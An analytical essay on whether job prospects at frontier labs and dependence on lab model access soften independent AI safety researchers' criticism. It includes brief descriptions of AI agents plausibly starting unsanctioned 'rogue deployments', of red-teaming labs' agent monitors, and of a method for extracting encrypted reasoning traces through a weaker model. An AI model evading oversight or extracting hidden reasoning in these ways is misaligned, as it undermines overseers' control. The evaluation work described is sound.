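# Do hopes of a lab job soften independent researchers' criticism of frontier AI labs?

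## The claim and what would count as holding back

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A much smaller set of separate organisations researches how to make AI systems safe and act as intended, which is called alignment. Some of these organisations also test the labs' models or review the labs' safety claims, which makes them third-party evaluators. Governments and journalists rely on them for an outside view of the labs. But many of their staff may one day apply to a lab, and people in the field have argued since at least 2024 about whether that prospect makes staff gentler critics.

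### The organisations and the pull of the labs

The oldest of these organisations is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which began with mathematical research and now mostly campaigns against building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. MIRI's *Announcing*, a newsletter from 2026, lists a book talk at Harvard, several interviews and a planned debate at Yale on whether to ban superintelligence. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) also combines research with public advocacy. Redwood Research works on ways to control an AI system even if it is trying to evade its overseers. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents. It is a nonprofit funded mainly by donations and has taken no funding from AI companies, though it uses free access to their models.

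Apollo Research tests whether models scheme, meaning that they pursue their own aims while appearing to cooperate. It was originally a nonprofit project, but in January it announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company committed to a public mission (Apollo Research, 2026). It has raised money from investors and is building monitoring products to sell, so a lab could be Apollo's customer as well as a future employer of its staff.

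Someone who wants AI to go well has an obvious reason to move to a lab, because the models are there and so are the people who decide how to train and release them. Labs also offer prestige and high pay. Shares account for some of the pay gap between labs and nonprofits. An older job page from METR, a nonprofit with no equity to give, described its pay as competitive with technology jobs in the San Francisco Bay Area "excluding equity". Anthropic can offer equity, and *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) values the company at $1.5 trillion at its November share offering.

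Others join because they think somebody should be on the inside to sound the alarm if a lab comes close to losing control of its systems. *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, an essay on whether to take such jobs, gives two reasons to doubt this plan: labs will probably keep the key information among senior staff, and an insider gets only one chance to speak. The motive still matters because it shows that a person can want a lab job while thinking badly of the lab.

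### The argument about jobs

The clearest early version of the claim comes from an online exchange among AI safety researchers in about May 2024. It treats criticism of labs as what economists call a public good. Everyone benefits when somebody checks a lab's plans, points out a broken commitment or explains a worry to a policymaker, but the critic alone bears the consequences, which on this argument include lost career options. A large share of the people entering AI safety would like the option of working at a lab. They believe, rightly in the proponent's view, that a reputation for criticising labs or their leaders would close off that option. So those who want to keep it hold back, and strong criticism comes only from people who have already given it up.

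The proponent named four other pressures alongside jobs:

- Labs have soft power, an influence over opinion that people underestimate, particularly in the Bay Area.
- Much of the field's money came from the labs and from Open Philanthropy, a large funder that the proponent saw as backing strategies that suited the labs.
- Groups that criticised labs, or took their concerns to the public, lost status. Some of the doubts about them were genuine, but they grew louder when the group was an open critic.
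- The field hands out jobs and standing for "good judgment", and since nobody can say exactly what that is, disagreeing with the prevailing view feels dangerous.

A researcher who was then publicly grading the labs' safety practices agreed that people often keep criticism to themselves because they fear the effects on themselves, their organisation or people connected with them. He disagreed with the rest, replying that the field needs accurate evaluation, which includes noticing what labs do well, and that criticism is not good by default. He was fairly sure that Open Philanthropy liked good criticism of the labs. He also thought that most complaints about Conjecture, an outspoken AI company, were fair rather than punishment for its views. Senior people in AI safety had responded to his grading almost entirely with praise, though he added that he was more likely to hear from those who approved.

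The proponent answered that the grading project was an easy case because it scored labs in detail, category by category, and did little to threaten them, least of all Anthropic, then the favourite lab of many senior safety researchers. The proponent expected a challenge to the labs' whole approach to be received less well. The example given was the responsible scaling policy, in which a lab promises to add safeguards as its models become more capable. A critic could mark a lab down for keeping this promise badly, or go further and argue that such promises are the wrong way to govern AI. The proponent conceded that criticising labs was less of a taboo than a year earlier.

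Both were reporting impressions. Neither counted anything or named anyone a lab had turned away for speaking out. Their agreement that some people hold back out of fear is useful because one of them was a partial sceptic. The exchange left open how many people do so and whether a lost job is what they fear.

The argument also confuses the hiring penalty, meaning the fall in a researcher's chance of a lab job that criticism causes, with researchers' fear of that penalty. Labs control the penalty, but fear of it can silence researchers even if no lab has ever penalized anyone for criticism. Labs have hired some outspoken critics, which is strong evidence that criticism doesn't always end a person's chances, but much weaker evidence about what a junior researcher with one published paper expects to happen to her.

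### Warning about AI and criticising a company

Counting alarming statements about AI would be a poor test of whether researchers are holding back. AI safety researchers make a great many of these statements, but labs make them too. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic among the signatories. According to the CAIS *Statement on AI Risk*, the aim was to open up discussion and make it widely known how many experts took the most severe risks seriously. Signing may well have taken courage for some people, but a researcher who signed was publicly agreeing with the heads of the three labs most likely to employ her.

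The argument about jobs concerns criticism of companies, rather than warnings about AI as a technology. Such criticism claims that a named firm did something wrong, such as breaking a commitment or releasing a model without proper tests. CAIS has issued warnings about AI, and it also led *The MisAnthropic Statement* of November 2026, which calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company".

A report can give a serious warning about the industry while avoiding comparisons between companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assesses the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. METR's main conclusion was that these agents could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, although they lacked the means to make such a deployment hard to stop. In a note on its own independence, METR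 adds that it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety.

Some statements fall in between. In calling for a ban on superintelligence, MIRI condemns what every leading lab is trying to do but accuses no particular lab. A lab employee could consistently endorse the ban if he thinks his company should build the technology only as long as its rivals are allowed to. Calling for a ban probably loses someone more goodwill at a lab than signing the 2023 sentence did, but it is poor evidence of whether that person would publicly criticize a specific decision by a particular lab. Someone who warns freely about AI but complains about a particular lab only in private fits the argument about jobs much better than someone who is quiet about everything.

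### What "softening" can mean

If independent researchers' public criticism is milder than the facts deserve, there could be several explanations, and only some of them involve self-censorship. Researchers self-censor when they believe a criticism but don't make it publicly because they fear the consequences.

The plainest case of holding back is a researcher who thinks that a lab has misled the public and publishes nothing about it. She might also publish but soften her wording, writing that the lab's testing "raises questions" when over dinner she would say that the lab broke its promise. Both are self-censorship if fear is the reason, but not if she is unsure of her facts, has no time, or thinks that talking to the lab privately will do more good.

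Real cases can be hard to classify. In the same note on independence, METR writes that its work depends on strong working relationships with companies and that this affected its judgement calls. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to the core assessment. A careful author with nothing to fear would also cut such a claim, so it matters whether METR held flattering claims to the same standard. METR deserves credit for disclosing this, and it stands by its conclusions. It attributes the pressure to needing the companies' cooperation and does not mention anyone's hope of a job.

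Researchers can also avoid trouble by their choice of topic. For example, someone who might have audited whether labs kept their commitments instead develops a new method for monitoring AI agents. Under the strict definition, this is not self-censorship unless she already suspected what the audit would find, because otherwise she has no belief about the result to withhold. The public still loses the criticism, and this form of softening is the hardest to see from outside because the researcher is doing good work on something else.

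A researcher who spends a year working closely with a lab's safety team may also sincerely come to think better of the lab. She may have learned things that outsiders do not know, or her wish to join the team may have biased her without her noticing. In either case she says what she believes, so she is not censoring herself. But her opinion is better informed in the first case and less reliable in the second, and a reader of her published work cannot easily tell which has happened.

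Finally, an organisation may sound milder because critics leave. Suppose a nonprofit has ten researchers, three of them harsh critics of the labs. One of the three takes a job at a lab and another leaves to run a campaign. Harsh critics now make up one in eight of the researchers instead of three in ten, so the organisation sounds milder even though nobody still there has changed what they say. This is a selection effect, a pattern that comes from who is in a group rather than from any change in behaviour. Lab jobs can cause it by drawing critics away, even if nobody is afraid to criticise the labs.

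Selection also complicates the 2024 argument. If fear of a hiring penalty keeps ambitious researchers quiet, the loudest critics will be people with no interest in a lab job. But the same pattern would appear without any fear, because people who think the labs are reckless are less likely to want to work at one.

### Conflict of interest

It takes much less evidence to show that a researcher has a conflict of interest than to show any of this. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025) uses a definition from the scholars Michael Davis and Andrew Stark. A person has a conflict of interest if she must exercise judgement on someone else's behalf and has an interest that tends to make that judgement less reliable than normal. Money is the usual example, but a loyalty or an emotion also counts.

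A third-party evaluator fits the first half of the definition well because the public relies on its verdict about a lab's model, but a mathematician who proves theorems about idealised agents fits it poorly because nobody relies on her to judge OpenAI. The hope of a lab job plausibly satisfies the second half for both. But Bosten and Kleinberg stress that having a conflict does not imply acting on it. A researcher who wants to work at Anthropic and publishes a harsh critique of it still has a conflict of interest. If a survey found that half the staff of some nonprofit hoped to join a lab, it would show that such conflicts were common there, but not that anyone had withheld criticism.

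Hopes of a lab job are also hard to count. Bosten and Kleinberg examined 58,687 papers on natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language, and treated any author's affiliation with a company as a conflict. By that measure, 27.65% of the papers had a conflict, and the share passed one in three in 2024. The method suits their purpose, but it groups nonprofits with universities, so a nonprofit researcher who applied for a lab job last week would count as having no conflict.

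The evaluators' published rules are also strongest on money. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) rules out payment that depends on an evaluation's result. Apollo also turns down separate grants and investments from organisations it evaluates, and it takes anyone with a financial interest in a company off that company's evaluation. None of the points it lists deals with staff members' future employment, though Apollo presents the list as partial. METR commits to reducing conflicts of interest where it can and disclosing the rest in its assessments of companies. Disclosure is simple for shares, but an evaluator who might apply to the lab next year may not know whether she has anything to declare.

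## How the prospect of a job could change what a researcher says

The hope of a lab job can change what a researcher says only if she wants the job, believes that criticising the lab would lower her chance of getting it, and minds that loss more than she values the good her criticism would do. If she thinks the lab won't care, or that the public badly needs to know, she will speak up even if she wants the job.

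### A model of the decision

Suppose a researcher at a nonprofit has found a serious flaw in a lab's safety testing and is deciding whether to publish it. Her choice depends on five quantities:

- B is the value she places on speaking. It is large if she thinks the criticism is important and likely to change something.
- V is how much better the lab job would be than whatever she would do otherwise.
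- p0 is the chance she thinks she has of getting the job if she stays silent.
- p1 is the chance she thinks she has if she criticises the lab.
- C covers all the other costs of speaking, such as the time it takes or the anger of a friend.

If she stays silent, she can expect p0 × V. If she speaks, she can expect p1 × V, plus B, minus C. So she speaks if

B > (p0 − p1)V + C

Here p0 − p1 is the hiring penalty, or rather her estimate of it.

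V includes pay, prestige and any good she expects to do at the lab, so the model applies even if she isn't selfish. Someone who cares only about making AI safe could stay silent because she thinks she would achieve more inside the lab than by publishing one critique.

C can be large even for someone who would never apply to a lab, because a harsh report may be about a friend's work. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, it would be hard to find a safety researcher in the San Francisco Bay Area without close friends, colleagues or lovers in their own office or at a frontier lab.

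In an imaginary example of the model, the researcher values the job at 100 points and speaking at 10, and speaking brings other losses of 3 points. She thinks she has a 20% chance of the job if she keeps quiet and a 5% chance if she publishes. She would therefore lose 15 points in job prospects by publishing, plus the other 3. This total of 18 is more than the 10 points she would gain from speaking, so she stays silent.

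Now suppose the lab doesn't hold criticism against applicants, so her chance would have been 20% either way. She would in fact have lost 3 points by publishing and come out 7 points ahead overall. The public still doesn't hear about the flaw, even though the lab has punished nobody. The table shows how her choice changes with her belief about p1.

| Believed chance if she criticises (20% if silent) | Cost in job prospects | Total cost of speaking | Choice if B is 10 |
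|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15 | 18 | Stays silent |
| 15% | 5 | 8 | Speaks |
| 20% | 0 | 3 | Speaks |
| 25% | −5 | −2 | Speaks |

Researchers could go on believing for a long time that labs penalize critics in hiring, even if they don't. A researcher who stays quiet never finds out what speaking up would have done. A critic who applies and is rejected may blame her criticism, even though four in five silent applicants in this example are rejected too.

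If critics are otherwise as good as other applicants, their applications fail 95% of the time with the penalty a researcher fears and 80% of the time without it. One failure is therefore very weak evidence of a penalty. A success is much stronger evidence against one, because it is four times as likely without a penalty. It would take about eight failures to cancel out one success. But failures are far more common either way, and a researcher who hears about several may well give them too much weight.

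The model also implies that the penalty can't be larger than p0. Someone with a 2% chance of a lab job can lose at most 2 percentage points, however vindictive the lab is. The incentive to keep quiet is therefore strongest for the people a lab would most like to hire, who may also be best able to find faults in its technical work.

The incentive to soften criticism should also differ between labs. A researcher who hopes to join one lab loses little by harshly criticizing a rival where she would never apply, so that criticism isn't good evidence that she is frank about the lab she hopes to join.

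In practice, the researcher usually makes several small choices about wording rather than a single choice about whether to speak. She could publish the flaw but leave out the name of the executive who approved the test. Naming him might add only 1 point to the value of speaking but lower her job prospects by 5. If she left him out, readers would still learn about the flaw, but not who was responsible for it.

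### How many people go on to work at labs

This incentive matters much only if many independent researchers have a real chance of a lab job. The clearest figure comes from Anthropic's fellowship, which funds people to do safety research for four months with mentors from the company. More than 200 people took part between early 2025 and autumn 2026. Anthropic reports that over 35% of fellows from past cohorts then joined the company to work full-time on AI safety.

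Anthropic gives a different figure in an advert for the programme, saying that 25–50% of fellows in previous cohorts received a full-time offer. If both figures cover the same cohorts, at least 70% of the fellows who received an offer accepted it.

That is a very high chance of a job, but it doesn't apply to the typical nonprofit researcher. Anthropic chose these fellows, and it tells applicants it is looking for people interested in a full-time role. The figure is more relevant to a researcher who is considering applying for the fellowship and has something critical to say about Anthropic in the meantime.

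It is much harder to find out how many people reach the labs from independent programmes. The largest is MATS, a charity that pairs researchers with mentors for 12 weeks in Berkeley or London. In September 2026, MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security* reported 631 participants since late 2021, with 75% of alumni working in AI alignment, transparency or security. Their employers include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, as well as METR, Redwood Research, Apollo Research and MIRI, but MATS gives no separate share for the labs.

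MATS's older figures also don't separate lab jobs from other safety jobs. When it advertised an earlier round, MATS counted more than 200 alumni in safety jobs, but this total combined the labs with nonprofits, the think tank RAND and the UK's AI Security Institute. In a 2024 MATS survey, 49% of the 72 alumni who responded were working or interning on alignment or control, a group that would include safety researchers at both Anthropic and Redwood. Only 1.4% were working on AI capabilities, which means making AI more powerful.

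One analyst went through the profiles of more than 600 alumni of MATS and eight other fellowships and estimated that about 30 of them, or 4.5%, worked at frontier labs. But he made the estimate quickly and left out anyone explicitly on a lab's safety team. Those are the jobs alignment researchers are most likely to want, so the true share at labs must be higher, perhaps much higher.

The programmes' own statistics also deserve some suspicion. In *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, Thomas-Walters (2026) audited 17 programmes and found that only two published a response rate for the survey behind their claims. Some gave conflicting figures in different places. Alumni with good jobs are probably keener to answer a survey about their careers, which would make the programmes' results look better than they are.

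The audit's main criticism was that none of the 17 programmes had compared its alumni with similar people who didn't take part, so nobody knows how many alumni would have found the same jobs anyway. That is a serious gap for anyone deciding whether to fund these programmes, but it matters much less here, because a trainee with a good chance of a lab job has something to lose whether or not the programme led to that chance.

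All these figures cover trainees. For people who already work at nonprofits, there are only individual cases. Evan Hubinger, for example, was a research fellow at MIRI when he mentored for MATS in summer 2022, and he later moved to Anthropic. People also move from labs to nonprofits, and METR's founder and several of its researchers came from frontier labs, according to Transformer.

Labs have been hiring. In a January 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, MATS co-director Ryan Kidd said that Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling every year. He added that hiring managers had money and vacancies but struggled to find good enough candidates.

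The number of applicants has also grown. Thomas-Walters cites an estimate by Weronika Żurek that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows will finish research programmes in 2026. The labs' safety teams are unlikely to have room for most of them, so many would have little to lose by criticising a lab. But they may not know this, and the model depends on what they believe.

### When criticism helps a researcher get hired

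Criticism can also raise a researcher's chance of a job (the last row of the table above). In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders at labs, nonprofits and other organisations. They most trusted their own experience of working with a candidate, followed by a strong endorsement from a colleague they trusted. This finding summarises impressions from the interviews rather than a count. Kidd gave a similar list in the interview with The Cognitive Revolution: a good piece of research with the candidate's name on it, enough technical skill, and references from trusted people.

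A careful technical critique of a lab can supply the first two. One example is *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, an August 2026 paper by Alexander Panfilov and colleagues that MATS features on its website. Labs send users their models' step-by-step reasoning only in encrypted blocks. The researchers passed these blocks to a weaker model from the same company and got it to print the reasoning in plain text. This worked on models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

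They then decoded 315,320 blocks that people had left in public code repositories, and recovered 182 credentials and 367 pieces of personal information. The result is embarrassing for three labs. But the researchers disclosed the problem responsibly and proposed fixes, and a security team at any of the three could reasonably see the paper as an excellent reason to hire them.

Calling for people to boycott a lab, or for the lab to stop training its models, however, shows little technical skill, though the call may be right. It also gives the lab a reason to hesitate about hiring the person, since someone who thinks the company should shut down might not stay long or keep its secrets. According to interviews by MATS, labs would consider outside candidates for safety research if they had specific expertise or "strong mission alignment". Someone who has campaigned against the lab will have trouble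 showing mission alignment, even if nobody there bears a grudge.

Being frightened of AI is no obstacle. Anthropic asks for fellows who are motivated by reducing catastrophic risks from it.

It isn't obvious whether auditing how well a lab has kept its promises would help or hurt a researcher's chances of a job there. An audit can be as detailed as any technical paper, but it shows diligence more than research ability, and it usually implies that particular people at the lab did something wrong.

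Suppose the imaginary researcher thinks that the lab's safety test has a technical flaw and that the lab should stop training larger models. She expects a 20% chance of the job if she says nothing, 25% if she publishes only the first criticism, and 2% if she publishes only the second. Before she counts B, the value of speaking, publishing the first leaves her 2 points better off and publishing the second leaves her 21 points worse off. B is 10, too little to make up for that loss, so she keeps the second criticism to herself.

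Her readers would consider her a frank and well-informed critic, and anyone who counted critical papers would count hers. The 2024 argument about jobs included a similar distinction between grading a lab and challenging its whole approach. If the model is right, hopes of a lab job could leave the amount of criticism unchanged, or increase it, while removing the criticism that questions whether the labs should be building frontier AI at all.

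The prospect of a job could lead a researcher to publish technical criticism of a company rather than question whether it should exist, but this effect has not been observed. A researcher trained in machine learning may publish technical criticism because she is good at it and has no particular expertise in the other question.

The same doubt applies to choosing a research topic. When MATS asked participants from its winter 2023–24 cohort which organisations interested them for a careers fair, the top three were Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. In an online discussion of the result, MATS explained that 44% of the cohort worked on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, and another 17% on overseeing or controlling AI systems. Labs had world-leading teams in these areas, so it was natural for participants to be interested in working there.

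A commenter replied that people probably wanted to join labs because of the research there, and also chose that research because they wanted to join labs. Both accounts fit the survey equally well.

The penalty for criticism is harder to predict because references matter in hiring. Even if a lab has no policy against critics, criticism can hurt someone's chances if a respected researcher dislikes it and gives a lukewarm opinion when a colleague asks. But a friendly reference can also protect a critic. MATS mentors have included Nicholas Carlini, now at Anthropic, and Arthur Conmy, now at Google DeepMind, and a mentor inside a lab can tell its hiring managers that a critic is careful and easy to work with. The same criticism is therefore probably less risky for a well-connected researcher than for an unknown one.

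### Why critics may look like people who don't want lab jobs

People who want lab jobs probably criticise labs less, but that wouldn't show that anyone was holding back.

Imagine 100 researchers who all say in public exactly what they think. Forty believe that the labs are reckless, and 60 believe that the labs are behaving reasonably. Few people want to work for a company they consider reckless, so suppose that only 4 of the 40 critics would like a lab job, compared with 36 of the other 60.

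| | Want a lab job | Don't want a lab job |
|---|---|---|
| Criticise the labs | 4 | 36 |
| Don't criticise the labs | 36 | 24 |

In this group, 10% of the people who want a lab job criticise the labs, compared with 60% of those who don't, and nine in ten critics don't want a lab job. This pattern is a selection effect. People's opinion of the labs determines both what they say and where they want to work, and nobody has withheld anything. An outsider could easily conclude, wrongly, that people who want lab jobs are afraid to criticise the labs.

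Fear could produce exactly the same table. Suppose instead that 60 of the 100 think the labs are reckless, and that this opinion is equally common among people who want a lab job (24 out of 40) and people who don't (36 out of 60). All 36 critics who don't want a lab job speak up. Of the 24 who do want one, 4 speak up and 20 keep quiet because they fear hurting their chances of getting it.

The two groups differ only in the private opinions of the 36 people who want lab jobs and don't criticise. In the first group, all 36 think the labs are behaving reasonably, but in the second group, 20 of them don't. A real group could easily include both people who think the labs are behaving reasonably and people who don't.

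Hiring then changes which researchers remain independent. Suppose the labs hire 20 of the 40 people in the first group who want to join, and 2 of those hired are critics. Critics' share of the group rises from 40% to 47.5% (38 of the remaining 80). The independent researchers would sound harsher, which is the opposite of what happens when a nonprofit loses its fiercest critics.

The share who want a lab job also falls, from 40% to 25%. A survey of nonprofit staff at that point would underestimate how many of the original 100 had a reason to hold back criticism, because half of those who did would already be working at a lab.

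## Dependence on labs for access to models

A researcher who would never take a lab job may still need a lab's help to do her work. Anyone can pay to use a commercial model, but some of the most informative tests need things that only the developer has. If an evaluator would have to abandon its main projects when a lab stopped cooperating, it has a reason to soften its criticism of that lab, even if none of its staff wants to work there.

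### What only a lab can provide

The most obvious example is pre-release access, which is permission to test a model, or see internal information about it, before its public release. Without this access, an evaluator can only warn people about a model already in use. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* labels past evaluations of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 as partnerships. METR tested the Chinese models DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 without company involvement, which was possible because anyone can download them.

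Evaluators also want versions of a model without safety training. A finished model will usually refuse to help build a weapon, so testers learn little about how much it could help someone who got round its safeguards. Labs have good reason not to sell these versions. Testers may also want to fine-tune (further train) a model to see how easily its behaviour changes. If the model is unreleased, they need the lab's agreement for that too.

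The step-by-step reasoning a model writes before it answers can show that it recognised a test or considered cheating. Labs mostly hide this reasoning from customers, but the four companies that took part in the Frontier Risk Report let METR test internal models and read their reasoning, according to *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, a Backlist collection of METR's posts.

Testing AI agents on long tasks also uses a lot of computing power. AI companies give METR free access that includes "significant free tokens" (tokens are the units of text by which labs charge). These tokens are probably the easiest kind of help to replace, because donations can buy them but can't buy access to unreleased models. According to METR's *Updates*, donors committed about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, which would buy a great many tokens.

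Finally, a lab can let evaluators work inside the company. Early in 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. Later that year, one employee from METR and one from Redwood Research did the same at OpenAI. The evaluators found new vulnerabilities in both exercises, and METR published summaries of each.

Anthropic went further in October, when it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it was giving a METR team "employee-like access" and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Kanehiro Akinai (2026) reported for the Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun that the team has six members. Anthropic gave them company hardware, a place to work and nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk assessment staff. It kept no veto over publication of their risk analysis.

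A lab chooses whether to grant each of these things, and can usually withdraw it. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers with an unqualified no, partly because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has there. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisors.

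Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier AI Auditing* that labs grant non-public access through bespoke contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that labs can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the resulting work. Three of the authors are from METR and two are from Apollo Research. People who depend on these contracts were therefore willing to put their names to a frank description of them, though authorship didn't commit anyone to every claim in the paper.

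METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, whereas Apollo Research generally asks the organisations it works for to pay a fair market rate. If a lab stopped working with Apollo, Apollo would therefore lose income as well as access. Apollo says it turns down work that would misrepresent its results. It also starts every new project at its strictest level of confidentiality, and anyone who wants to share more has to justify it. So if Apollo says little about a finding, the reason may be its own confidentiality policy rather than anything the lab did.

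### From agreement to publication

METR's review of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report shows where a lab can affect a review's result. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development.

METR reviewed the section on automated research, so its verdict covered only that risk. A lab can get a favourable review without anybody writing anything false if it steers evaluators towards its strongest section. There is no sign that Anthropic did so.

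Anthropic gave METR non-public material, and METR also drew on what it had learned during a previous review. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic had shared unredacted drafts, answered written questions and let METR interview staff. That is generous access, but an evaluator in this position sees what the lab shows it and can't search the lab's files for what is missing. Sometimes an evaluator sees much less. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied solely on Anthropic's internal report from August and described their review as relatively lightweight.

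A review can also come too late to affect a release. METR (2026) published the review of the February report on 8 May, when Opus 4.6 was already on sale. Before a release, the usual problem is lack of time. METR gave OpenAI an interim report on GPT-5 on 1 August 2025, and the finished report is dated 7 August in METR's list of evaluations.

After Anthropic responded to the draft, METR had two versions of its review, the original and an update that accounted for changes it expected Anthropic to make to the Risk Report. METR published both, with an appendix on the differences, and recommended the original. This is a good safeguard because if Anthropic had talked METR into a kinder verdict, readers could have seen that by comparing the two versions.

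Labs have had quite different rights over what METR publishes, even within the same year.

| METR's work in 2026 | The lab's rights | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report | Each company approved which of its non-public evidence METR could disclose, but had no editorial control | Apart from exceptions noted in the report, no further redacted information was important to METR's conclusions |
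| October review of Anthropic's misalignment section | Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it | Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR made minor changes after its feedback |
| November assessment of how far AI speeds up research at Anthropic | Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had done so and whether the findings depended on it | Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative |

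In October, Anthropic could have blocked publication but changed almost nothing. Its formal powers were weaker in November, but it used them heavily. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. This is plausible because the assessment was about what makes AI research faster. METR could share its main conclusions freely, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

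Readers still couldn't check the verdict. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, had warned about this in September. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI, so it is premature to talk about "auditing" it, and the evidence should be public so that nobody has to rely on opaque judgment. If METR had softened its reading of the redacted evidence, outsiders could not have known.

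Finally, a lab decides whether to work with an evaluator again. If it disliked a review, it can invite someone else next time without having to punish anyone. Anthropic is also using SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, and is talking to others. Having more evaluators should increase scrutiny, but it also lets a lab favour the least critical. Brundage and colleagues want standardised terms of engagement to prevent this.

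### Whether access has softened the findings

METR strongly criticised the February report's argument, which it did not think adequately supported the conclusion, but it was mild about the risk. Anthropic had relied on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the survey was too small, its answer options too coarse and its questions badly framed. METR's earlier research had also found that people give poorly calibrated answers to this kind of question. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no" when it summarised the results.

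METR also found a gap in Anthropic's reasoning. Anthropic argued that its models could not fully automate research, but AI could greatly speed up research before that point, which could also be dangerous.

METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low based on Anthropic's evidence alone. It agreed because of evidence that had appeared since Opus 4.6's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of any public report of the model automating a key field.

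METR gave a reasonable explanation of which evidence had persuaded it, though a suspicious reader could think it reached the conclusion Anthropic wanted as a favour. Opus 4.6 had been available to the public for months, so someone would probably have noticed if it could replace a research team. METR also pointed out that Anthropic had miscounted its own survey, which an evaluator trying to please the company would be unlikely to do.

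METR's later reviews of the August report follow a similar pattern. In a heading in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) summarized the October review as questioning the method but affirming that the risk was low. In November, METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It added that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

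That review drew on a private version of the Risk Report, which was less reassuring than the public one. Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic had added in private that a more than twofold speed-up seemed plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Access made the published criticism sharper in this case, because no outsider could have made that comparison without seeing the private report.

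A paper written jointly with a lab would be harder to interpret, even if it were unflattering. If an evaluator and a lab published a finding that one of the lab's training methods taught models to please their graders instead of the people they were meant to serve, this would show that the lab could accept bad news about its methods. It would be weaker evidence that the lab could accept criticism of the company's conduct, because the finding wouldn't accuse it of misleading anyone or breaking a promise. A lab's own safety team would want this kind of technical criticism, which resembles the papers that could help a researcher get hired.

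Readers also see only the reviews that evaluators manage to publish. Suppose evaluators finish ten assessments and labs block the three most damaging. The other seven might contain plenty of honest criticism, but readers would have no way of knowing about the three that were blocked. This could happen under some of the terms METR has accepted. Anthropic could have vetoed the October review, and a company could drop out of the exercise behind the Frontier Risk Report without any public announcement.

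A lab's asking for few changes doesn't rule out influence either, because an author who knows that the lab will read the draft can leave out a risky sentence before anyone objects. METR has admitted that it left some unflattering claims out of the Frontier Risk Report, which shows how ordinary such decisions are. Sato, a METR employee, listed what METR redacted from its GPT-5 evaluation: details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some context about the interim report. He said that none of this affected the conclusions. His statement is reassuring about the redactions, but we can't know from it what METR might have written if it had never needed OpenAI again.

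Labs can also see praise before it is published. One outside safety researcher with employee-level access at Anthropic wrote an enthusiastic public post about the arrangement and suggested that it could reduce conflicts of interest. The post ended with a note that Anthropic's communications team had seen it first. The researcher may have been sincere, but few readers would take the post as seriously as one the company hadn't seen.

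### Whether labs have cut off critics

METR's *Updates*, which go back to 2023, include no case of a lab withdrawing or refusing access because of criticism. The record with Anthropic suggests that the company did not retaliate against METR for criticizing it. METR published its harsh review of the February report in May, tested Claude Opus 5.5 before its release in September, and got employee-like access in October.

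But METR might not tell the public if a lab did shut it out. METR's rules on confidential information (2026) cover its relationships with labs as well as the models themselves. In them, METR warns staff against confirming that it *doesn't* have access to something, because people could then work out what it does have access to. An employee who knew about a refusal would therefore probably have to keep quiet about it, so the lack of public cases is only modest evidence that there are none.

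Even a known refusal would be hard to interpret. When a critic asked Anthropic in 2024 to let outside auditors test its models, an employee reasonably asked how a lab should choose if dozens of organisations wanted to be auditors, and whether they would keep their access secure. In August 2026 METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models, although it believed they had reached nothing sensitive. A lab that turned an evaluator away after such an incident might be worried about security, annoyed by a bad review, or both.

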